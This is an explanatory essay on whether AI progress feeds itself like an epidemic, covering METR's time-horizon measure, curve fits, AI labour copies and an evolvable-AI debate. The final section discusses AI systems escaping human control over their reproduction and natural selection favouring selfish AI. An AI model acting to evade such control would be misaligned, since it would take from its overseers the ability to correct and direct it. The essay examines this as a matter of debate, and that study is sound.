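# Does AI progress feed itself as a virus does? The case for and against recursive self-improvement

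## How epidemics grow and how AI progress is measured

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. It is a feedback loop, meaning that what the system produces becomes an input to what it produces next. Epidemics are also feedback loops, because each infected person can infect others. Since 2025, several writers have compared the state of AI to the first weeks of Covid-19. Two essays did much to start the dispute over that comparison, and critics replied that AI has no equivalent of infection.

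Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" in September 2025. He recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating the Covid-19 pandemic as a remote possibility or a local problem long after it could be predicted by extrapolating case numbers. He thought commentators on AI were making the same mistake when they saw a model fail at a task and concluded that models would keep failing. His main evidence came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR had found that the length of the software tasks a leading model can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months. He also cited GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. If these trends continued, he expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour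 day by mid-2026, and at least one model to match experts across many industries by the end of that year.

The second essay reached far more people. In *Something Big Is Happening*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs a small AI company called OthersideAI, told his friends and family that they were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. He also used METR's trend, with a doubling time of four to seven months, but much of his case came from his own work. He described an app to a model, left his desk for four hours and came back to a finished product. To explain the progress, Shumer argued in the long version of the essay, which Twyman (2026) reposted in *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, that AI companies taught their models to write code first because building AI takes a lot of code. In his account, a model that codes well can "help build the next version of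 itself", and the next version codes better.

Shumer's passage about code is a claim about why the growth happens, which makes his argument different in kind from Schrittwieser's. The claim could be false even if every point on METR's graph is right. Schrittwieser's argument requires only a steady trend and an audience that is bad at extending one. The philosopher Will MacAskill has used the early pandemic to make the same point. As *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* retells it, the press reassured readers that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China, while people who looked at the growth rate expected millions of cases.

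### How an epidemic grows and why it stops

An infected person passes the virus to some of the people they meet, so the number of new cases is proportional to the number of present cases. Epidemiologists measure this spread with the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. Suppose it is 2.5 and five days pass between generations of infections. A hundred new cases lead to 250 after five days, 625 after ten, 1,563 after fifteen and 9,766 after twenty-five. After *n* generations the number of new cases is 100 × 2.5ⁿ, and the doubling time is 5 × ln 2 / ln 2.5, or about 3.8 days.

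In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends the "rule of 72" for both infections and investments. Under this rule, something that grows by x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods. Cases here grow by about 20% a day, so the rule gives a doubling time of 3.6 days, close to the actual 3.8. Kucharski also points out that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so at this pace 300 cases would become about 300,000 in 38 days. The news reports MacAskill had in mind gave the number of cases correctly but left out the growth rate.

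Whether an outbreak grows or shrinks depends on whether the reproduction number is above or below 1. At 0.8, a hundred cases lead to 80, then 64, then 51, and the outbreak dies out however large it was at the start.

The reproduction number also falls as the epidemic spreads, because a virus can infect only people who are still susceptible, and each infection (leaving aside reinfection) removes one of them. If people mix evenly, the reproduction number at any moment is 2.5 multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible. Once 20% are immune, it is 2.0, and cases double every five days instead of every 3.8. Once 60% are immune, it is 1, so each case only replaces itself, and new cases decline from there. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the virus keeps spreading, and in the simplest model an epidemic that nobody tries to stop eventually infects about 89% of the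 population. Real epidemics usually slow earlier because frightened people stay at home.

### Three curves that begin alike

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. In super-exponential growth, the rate itself rises. Logistic growth starts out exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, much as total infections do. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and roughly double in the first period. The super-exponential quantity grows by 100% in the first period, 105% in the second, 110% in the third, and so on. The logistic quantity has a ceiling of 1,000.

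| Period | Exponential | Super-exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 18.5 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 92 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 495 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,912 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 18,565 | 804 |

The curves are close in the early rows because the effects that later separate them are still small. Logistic growth slows in proportion to the share of its ceiling already reached, which is under 2% at period 4. A growth rate that rises by five points each period has also had little time to compound. Measurement error makes the curves hard to tell apart for longer. The error bars on METR's figures have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, according to a note by one of the time-horizon study's main authors (METR, 2026). With an error of that size, a single measurement could not reliably distinguish the first two columns before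 about period 8, although a long run of measurements does better.

Analysts usually plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, super-exponential growth bends upward, and logistic growth bends towards the horizontal. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues that models were bound to improve, but that METR's graph is remarkable because its line is straight, which means that the doubling time stayed fixed.

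People do try to predict when growth will start to level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic) describes how a team from Wharton, the business school, fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and forecast the likely path. The next model released departed from that path. The essay grants that every exponential levels off eventually, but argues that the levelling need not begin when someone happens to be analysing the data. Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and expect too much growth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when AI will be able to take over coding work. The METR note reports that changing a single parameter in this model, which sets how super-exponential the time horizon's growth will be, can move that date from 2028 to 2050. There is hardly any data yet for estimating that parameter.

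Epidemiologists can solve this problem by studying the process behind the curve: how fast the virus replicates, how likely its carriers are to recover, and how many people remain susceptible. For AI, the corresponding process is how companies make new models.

### How a new model is made

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. To develop a new one, researchers first think of changes to the network's design or training method and try them out on small models. This takes experimental compute, meaning computing power spent on testing ideas. They then use the changes that helped in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the weights until the network predicts its training text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure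 strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Finally, staff test the model, fix the problems they can and release it.

AI progress depends on four inputs. Computing power limits the size of training runs and the number of experiments. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and algorithmic efficiency doubles when a given result takes half the computation. Data include the text for the first stage of training and the tasks and rewards for the second. Researchers decide what to try and interpret the results.

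Programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can run the code and check it. But there are "no compilers for law", Kahn (2026) writes in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*. AI companies therefore pay firms such as Mercor to recruit accountants, lawyers and doctors to judge the models' answers. Such judgements are inconsistent. On GDPval, human experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time.

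In a 2025 talk at AI Engineer, an industry conference, METR's Joel Becker took a straight line on a logarithmic plot as his default forecast, because such lines have persisted through large changes of scale. He said slower growth in the inputs to AI progress could flatten the line. It could steepen if AI improved its own software in a loop, or if there were an advance comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

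Such a loop has to run through the inputs. A model's weights do not change when it writes a program for its developer, so the work does not make that model more capable. The model can contribute to its successor, for example by writing training code that wastes less computing power, finding the fault that stalled a run, producing and grading practice tasks, or carrying out an experiment that a researcher designed. This work increases capability only once a new or further-trained model exists, so the closest equivalent to the five days between infections is the time from one model to the next.

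Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sorts AI's help with AI development into stages. From 2023 to 2025, people asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their own files. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and current agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The stage that Anthropic labels "closing the loop", in which agents build and train models themselves, has no date. The stages are easy to confuse. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) found that, as OpenAI described it, the model had managed deployments, debugged and handled test results. This was real help with making a model, but well short of making one. Some news outlets still ran headlines saying that the model had built itself, and Shumer emphasized OpenAI's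 statement that it had been "instrumental in creating itself".

### The time horizon

Both essays use METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of roughly 170 tasks, most of them in software and AI research, and estimated some of the times instead. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

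A model can therefore fail at some tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones. One with a four-hour horizon might complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Models also usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so the horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and Schrittwieser's forecast of a full day's independent work does not follow from an eight-hour horizon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, complained with some justification in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that Shumer had mentioned neither the 50% criterion nor the restriction to coding.

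In its note, METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the horizon measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because it had too few long tasks to estimate it more precisely. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. METR also warns against treating the horizon as a measure of how much work AI takes over. If a model's horizon doubles and it needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each may take more of a person's time.

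METR's tasks also differ from real work in ways that METR itself had listed, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases its case partly on these differences: a computer scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. METR's Megan Kinniment devised a 16-point "messiness" score to measure how close the tasks are to ordinary work, and she told IEEE Spectrum that most were not very messy. Models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far if the question is how fast models are improving at checkable software tasks, which make up a good part of AI research, but he is right that conclusions about whole jobs need other evidence. METR has since partly addressed his objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities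 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements, and the new collection includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests are useful only for a short time. A new test starts out too hard, but models improve until the best ones score close to 100% and the test no longer separates them. Scores on different tests also can't be compared directly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions on which the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. The exam is clearly harder than MMLU, an older test that no longer separates the best models, but nobody can tell from the two scores how much harder it is.

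The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put many such tests on one scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that a model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch AI then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. The scale can also continue after an old benchmark stops being useful, provided that some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks.

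The index is broader than the time horizon, and the two can give different results. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached a horizon of about sixteen hours, which alarmed many people, but Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the ECI. The index still has the faults of the benchmarks it averages. If benchmarks favour tidy questions with checkable answers, so does the index. A single number also cannot show that a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at reading a diagram.

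The ECI also lacks a natural zero, so only differences between scores carry meaning. A score of 150 is not "25% more capable" than 120, whereas infection counts can be compared as ratios. Growth can also be exponential on one scale and linear on another. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, as the ECI itself does when progress is steady. Researchers can still look for a change in the ECI's slope, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR did this when it assessed progress at Anthropic. This method assumes that a point gained near the top of the scale is worth as much as one near the bottom. The time horizon has a related problem. METR's note mentions the argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, in which case the horizon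 must at some stage grow super-exponentially, even if the underlying ability rises steadily.

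## The argument that AI has nothing like infection behind it

The commonest objection to the Covid comparison is that a virus copies itself and AI does not. Readers of Schrittwieser's essay replied that researchers in early 2020 could trust the exponential curve because they knew what was producing it, whereas nobody had shown what would keep METR's line going up. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

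1. People could extrapolate the early epidemic because they knew its mechanism, infection.
2. A trend without a known mechanism does not justify the same confidence.
3. Outside effort produces the trend in AI. Companies supply more money, chips and researchers, and AI itself contributes nothing comparable to infection.
4. So the comparison with Covid-19 fails.

To answer this argument, Schrittwieser has to deny that extrapolation requires a mechanism. Shumer proposes a mechanism, AI that helps to build its successor, so he has to show that AI is really doing this.

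### What forecasters knew about the virus

According to *How to predict AI wrong* (2024), the way to forecast Covid-19 was to estimate from the early outbreaks how contagious the virus was, and then judge whether the world could contain it. Knowing the mechanism also let epidemiologists work out the effect of a change before it showed up in the death figures. When the Alpha variant was spreading, Kucharski pointed out that a virus that spreads 50% more easily soon kills more people than one that is 50% deadlier. The extra deadliness multiplies deaths by 1.5 once, while the extra transmissibility multiplies cases by 1.5 in every generation, which makes 7.6 times as many after five generations.

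*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues instead that some people got Covid-19 right because they trusted the exponential trend. The two explanations are compatible. Forecasters estimated the reproduction number largely from the growth in cases, so they did rely on the trend, but they also knew from the mechanism of infection what kind of curve to expect and what could bend it.

Even so, knowing how infection spreads helped forecasters less than the sceptical argument suggests. In *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, Bhide complained of "epidemiological hubris", by which he meant treating the equation for infections as known and the reproduction number as constant. He wrote that an exponential curve fits the early Covid-19 cases, but would also have fitted the growth in website visitors early in the internet bubble of 1999. He was right about the reproduction number, which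 changed whenever people changed how often they met. Forecasters could use their knowledge of infection to predict rapid growth over the next few weeks and an eventual end, but not the date or height of the peak.

### Extrapolating without a mechanism

Some critics of AI forecasting think that extending a trend without a causal explanation is worthless, and one has called it "mysticism". They cite the physicist David Deutsch, who said in a TED talk that a forecast of this kind amounts to saying that a wizard did it. Their best example is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, about 300-fold in three years. Six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the present output of the world economy. But world output grows by 3 or 4% a year, and extending that trend contradicts the revenue forecast. A forecaster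 has to think about causes to decide which trend will continue.

That seems a decisive objection to extending the revenue trend for six years. It is a much weaker objection to Schrittwieser, who extended METR's trend by little more than a year, which is too short for such a contradiction to appear.

Some long trends have also continued without anything like infection. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but solar power kept growing. Solar panels do not make more solar panels. Solar power grows because manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply as they make more of them, and cheaper panels sell better. *How to predict AI wrong* therefore treats solar power as a reason to study manufacturing and costs, not as a justification for extending trend lines. But someone who knew nothing about factories and just extended the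 line would still have made better forecasts than the agency.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is closer to the sceptics' picture of AI. The trend depended on outside effort from engineers and investors at every step, and it still lasted for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M3 Max had about 92 billion in 2023, or 25 doublings in 52 years. People announced the end of the trend many times before it began to slow.

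Other trends like this have stopped. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes how the record for aircraft speed rose as jets replaced propellers and later engines replaced the first jets. It stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because the last type of engine had reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for another. He thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this. He agrees with the critics that understanding the process is the best way to forecast, but disagrees about what to do when nobody fully understands it. For instance, people know what data centres cost, but not why larger models keep getting better or whether that will continue.

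For such cases Alexander recommends Lindy's law. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's life, a trend that has lasted *t* years has a *t* / (*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, so *t* was seven when he wrote in 2026. The formula gives a 50% chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years and a 22% chance that it ends within two. He argues that anyone who says AI will level off before it becomes dangerous should either produce a model of the process or explain why Lindy's law is not the right default.

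The rule is rough, and its result depends heavily on when the trend began. The first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. If the relevant trend began then, the chance of it ending within two years of when Alexander wrote was about 55%, not 22%.

Forecasters can predict the course of an epidemic much better if they know the mechanism behind it. In an outbreak that starts with a hundred cases in a country of 60 million, with a reproduction number of 2.5, five days between generations and no change in people's behaviour, new cases peak at about day 70. Lindy's law, which uses only how long growth has already lasted, gives a median of ten more days of growth on day 10, when about sixty remain, and sixty more on day 60, when about ten remain.

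Alexander's examples are also biased. He collected cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off sooner than it did, such as the United Nations' repeated forecasts that the fall in birth rates would soon slow. These cases show that the mistake is common, but not how common it is compared with the opposite mistake of expecting a trend to last too long, which investors have often made in stock-market bubbles.

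Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it does very badly or not at all. On this view, a forecaster who only extends existing trends will underestimate AI, because most of its future economic value lies in tasks that have no trend to extend yet.

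The claim that a trend without a known mechanism gives no grounds for confidence is too strong if taken literally. A steady trend is some evidence about the next year or two, and less and less about the years after that. The sceptics also say that money, chips and researchers produce progress in AI. If they are right, the trend has a known mechanism, so the claim doesn't apply to it, and a forecaster can ask how long each of those inputs will keep growing. Alexander reports that people who study this expect companies to be able to scale up at the current rate for another few years.

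Unlike infection, this mechanism needs somebody to pay for it. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes the boom as a set of bets, worth trillions of dollars, that the technology, the demand for it and the supply of chips, power and data will all keep growing together. If investors change their minds and stop buying chips, growth could slow regardless of what the technology can do.

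### The logistic curve that put the turning point in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that a curve that levels off fits METR's own data about as well as an exponential one. All three authors work at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its business school, Wharton, and this is the Wharton paper at the top of Alexander's list of trends declared finished too soon. It became a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, with a nearly identical abstract and a new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

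Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

*h* = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁*d* + δ₂)),

where *h* is a model's time horizon, *d* is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve stops steepening at its turning point, which METR had placed far in the future when it tried a similar fit. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025.

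A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so the date of the turning point implies a limit. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdko gives METR's figures at the time for the models on either side of that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve with its turning point between those figures levels off between three and four hours.

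Much of the disagreement with METR comes from how each side measured error. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A curve that gave it two minutes would be wrong by a factor of 60, but would add only about 4 to the sum of squared errors, measured in minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would add 188. The logistic fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last half-dozen models, and most curves look nearly straight over so short a period.

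On this measure the logistic curve fits far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, because the exponential was fitted to minimise a different quantity. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

With their second model, they try to supply a mechanism. They treat an AI's horizon as the product of two parts, the abilities of the underlying language model and an added boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own logistic curve. They estimate that the first part passed its turning point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. They also prove that if several technologies multiply one another and each follows a logistic curve, total growth starts out exponential, slows as one technology after another nears its limit, and stops after the last. Growth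 can continue only if people keep inventing new technologies on the scale of reasoning, and on this reading METR's forecast assumes that they will.

This is a coherent account of how AI could progress quickly for years without any feedback from AI. But the theorem does not explain the straight line on METR's graph very well. The growth rate it predicts falls each time one of the technologies levels off, so on a logarithmic axis the line should already have been flattening while reasoning was taking over.

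Later models went far above the simple logistic curve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic "effectively" debunked the paper by releasing new models on the day it appeared, but the releases alone could not do that because METR still had to measure the models. Some contrary evidence already existed. In mid-January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher who had since joined METR. This model was not among the 15 in the fit, and its horizon was already above the implied ceiling, although METR's margin of error included values below it.

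Claude Mythos then reached a horizon of about sixteen hours in the spring, more than four times the highest ceiling consistent with the fit. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, also underestimated growth. At that rate, the horizon would have a little more than tripled in the year after o3, but it grew roughly tenfold.

The two-part model is harder to check because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and only then flattens. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR's original plot ended with Mythos in May. The plot therefore stops just before the two forecasts diverge. METR's later plot shows continuing gains, which fits poorly with a plateau, but it uses longer tasks and so doesn't test the forecast on the original ones.

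The body of the Wharton paper is more cautious than its abstract. Ge and colleagues write there that continued exponential growth is plausible, that data alone cannot rule out either that or a slowdown, and that they mean their method as an alternative to METR's, not as a definitive rebuttal. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which fits several curve shapes to METR's data, reaches a similar conclusion. This weaker claim has held up better against later AI models than the logistic forecast did. Predicting when growth will slow therefore requires evidence other than the curve.

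Nguyen and Fithian give a further reason not to read too much into the shape of METR's trend. They reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and METR's method did not assume this growth, because it calculates horizons without using release dates. But unlike a doubling of infections, which always means twice as many infected people, a doubling of the horizon can be a large or small gain in ability, depending on where it starts.

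### Coogan's objection concerns the ceiling

In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan of the technology show TBPN rejects Shumer's comparison for another reason. He points out that Covid-19 cases grew exponentially only for a short time. They followed a logistic curve, and had to, because there are only eight billion people to infect.

This is true, but it does not weaken the comparison with February 2020. The limit was then too far away to affect the next few months. Starting from the 300 cases outside China that the press found reassuring, the virus could double almost 25 times before it ran out of people to infect.

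Coogan's objection also leaves open what drives the growth, and his forecasts could be right whether or not AI contributes to its own progress. An epidemic feeds its own growth and still has a ceiling, while a technology that depends wholly on outside effort can have a very distant ceiling, or none that anyone can identify. Coogan accepts that AI is growing exponentially now, and he thinks it has more room to grow than the virus had. He estimates that if energy sets the limit, AI could grow by about fifteen orders of magnitude, or fifty doublings, before it used the whole output of the sun. He expects bottlenecks to turn the effects on daily life into a series of S-curves long before then, with some jobs changing quickly and others hardly at all.

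### What would show that AI drives its own progress

The rest of the sceptical argument depends on the claim that outside effort produces the trend. In replies to Schrittwieser, sceptics considered two ways AI might feed its own growth. They accepted that better models attract more investment, but expected the money to run out. They dismissed the idea that better models might help to develop still better ones, saying that coding agents sped up some programming but not the development of new models.

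METR's graph cannot show whether AI progress feeds itself. If companies double their spending every year, capability can grow exponentially without feedback, and growth with a modest amount of feedback could follow the same straight line. The amount of feedback can also change over time. The virus was infectious from the first case, but AI systems could have contributed almost nothing to AI research in 2023 and a good deal by 2026.

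Evidence that today's AI systems cause a measurable part of later growth in capability would refute the sceptics' claim. The ideal experiment would compare two companies with the same money, chips and staff, only one of which could use AI in its research. Suppose the time horizon of the best models then doubled every seven months at the company using AI and every eight months at the other. AI would be responsible for an eighth of the first company's growth rate.

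No company is likely to run this experiment, so the evidence has to be less direct. Researchers can time the same research task with and without AI, or check whether capability is growing faster than the increase in money, chips and staff would explain. The share of a company's code that AI writes is much weaker evidence, because writing code may not be what limits the pace of research. A speedup after researchers adopted AI tools is not enough either if budgets rose in the same months.

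If AI contributes even an eighth of the growth rate, the claim that it contributes nothing comparable to infection is false. That would not show that the growth could continue without the outside effort. An outbreak with a reproduction number of 0.8 also spreads by infection, but it dies out unless new cases keep arriving from outside.

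## Copying an AI system and improving one

A virus spreads by making copies of itself, and the copies don't have to be any better than the original. If the coronavirus had never mutated, it would still have caused a pandemic. AI progress is a different kind of growth. A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, but the copy is no more capable than the original. A million copies of OpenAI's o3 would each have the same time horizon as a single copy. (A company can get somewhat better results by letting a hundred copies try the same task and keeping an answer that passes a test, but only if the task has a test.)

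The number of copies and the system's capability can therefore each grow without the other. For example, a company that buys more chips can run more copies of a model that never improves. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes the same distinction from a biological perspective, granting that recursive self-improvement could cause problems but adding that "it is not replication".

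Copies also need something to run on. A virus uses the cells it infects, whereas a model needs chips that somebody has paid for. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the number of copies a company can run as

*N* = *A* × *K* / *c*,

where *K* is the computing power the company sets aside for running models, *c* is the computing power one copy needs to begin with, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1. Suppose a company can run 100,000 copies. If it doubles its chips, it can run 200,000, and if it keeps the same chips but doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can also run 200,000. The formula uses one efficiency for both training and running a model, which is a simplification, because a discovery that makes training cheaper need not make the finished model cheaper to run. But the cost of running models has in fact fallen very quickly. Epoch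 AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall in the cost of a given level of performance at about 13-fold a year since 2023.

### Copies as research workers

Copying matters for progress because the copies can do work. A company that wants another good AI researcher has to find one, and there are few. If it had a model that could do a researcher's whole job, it could run as many copies as it had chips for.

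*How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), by the non-profit research organisation Forethought, says that the leading AI companies had only a few hundred people working on software, which it defines as training algorithms, artificially generated data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power. Once AI could do these people's jobs, the workforce could quickly grow to the equivalent of millions of human workers. Forethought argues that the companies would not have to wait for new factories or chips.

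This assumes that the companies already have enough chips for millions of copies and are willing to use them for research. The first assumption looks reasonable. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the chip memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. A million copies would need 0.6% to 3% of that memory. But many companies will own it, and they will also want it for paying customers and for experiments.

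An agent also differs from a worker in that it may be able to do only part of the job. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divided the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that models process in a day by the number that a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. This gave about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do. If AI can do 60% of a researcher's tasks, more copies will get through that 60% faster, but people will still have to do the other 40%. AI would have to do the whole job before it could supply the millions of workers that Forethought describes.

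The quality of each copy also matters. Tom Davidson of Forethought says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps fewer than a hundred top researchers are responsible for today's biggest innovations. His scenario of thousands or millions of copies assumes that each works at the level of a top scientist. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might clear a backlog of routine work but still not come up with the ideas that those few people do.

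Even with copies of top scientists, Forethought expects research to speed up by much less than the number of researchers grows. Going from 300 researchers to 3 million would be a 10,000-fold increase in labour, but its very speculative estimates of the initial speed-up range from 2 to 20 times. The copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and training a new leading model takes about three months. They would also compete with the experiments for chips, so Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that copies no better than the best human researchers may not be worth running.

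*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a second Forethought paper, illustrates what could happen after automation. A company begins with 30,000 AI researchers that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast as people. It ends with 30 million that think 120 times as fast and are far more capable. Their total thinking time rises 4,000-fold, from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion. The illustration assumes that the company's effective computing power, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, has grown a million-fold. If the gains in number, speed and capability multiply, a factor of 250 is left to make each researcher more capable.

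Forethought holds hardware constant in the model behind this illustration, so all growth has to come from better software. It also assumes that the amount of research labour is proportional to the level of the software. This second assumption links copying to improvement, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then look for better algorithms. Copying alone would stop as soon as the chips were full. The number of copies does not determine whether improvements come fast enough to keep the process going.

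### The argument over evolvable AI

Some biologists take the comparison with living things more literally. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge, and they distinguish two ways this could happen.

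In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. A developer might start with several versions of a model's instructions, have a computer alter them at random, test each version on a benchmark, keep the best and repeat. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal. Systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those best at getting copied become more common. The standard example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* recounts how Tierra, without anyone intending it, produced parasites and then parasites that lived off those parasites.

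Müller and colleagues fear that breeding could turn into the second scenario. One reason is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Another reason is that AI could evolve faster than organisms do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that AI could pass on abilities acquired during its "life" and could improve by design, while organisms have to wait for useful mutations. An AI would also not have to be cleverer than people to harm them, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

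Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had made a related argument in 2023. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and descendants inherit the differences that cause this. Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies already meets all three conditions, and that it will favour selfish AI systems because natural selection usually favours selfishness.

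In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions may hold but reject what Hendrycks infers from them. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced meek and obedient dogs, because breeders kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. The deciding factor is who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and becomes feral if it escapes their control. On this test current AI is domesticated, since people choose which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not compete with other models in the wild and produce GPT-5 as its offspring. Boudry and Friederich do not think this makes AI safe. An army could breed AI systems for killing, as people have bred some dogs for fighting, and those systems would also be domesticated.

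Müller and colleagues replied that this picture assumes central control. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, alter and share those models. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and a criminal for whatever gets past a filter.

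Boudry answers that breeding can be the work of many people. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, with no common plan, produced most crops and breeds. He adds that people who want different things will shape AI in different ways, which makes a single selfish type less likely. If a criminal adapts a model for crime, the danger comes from the criminal's goals.

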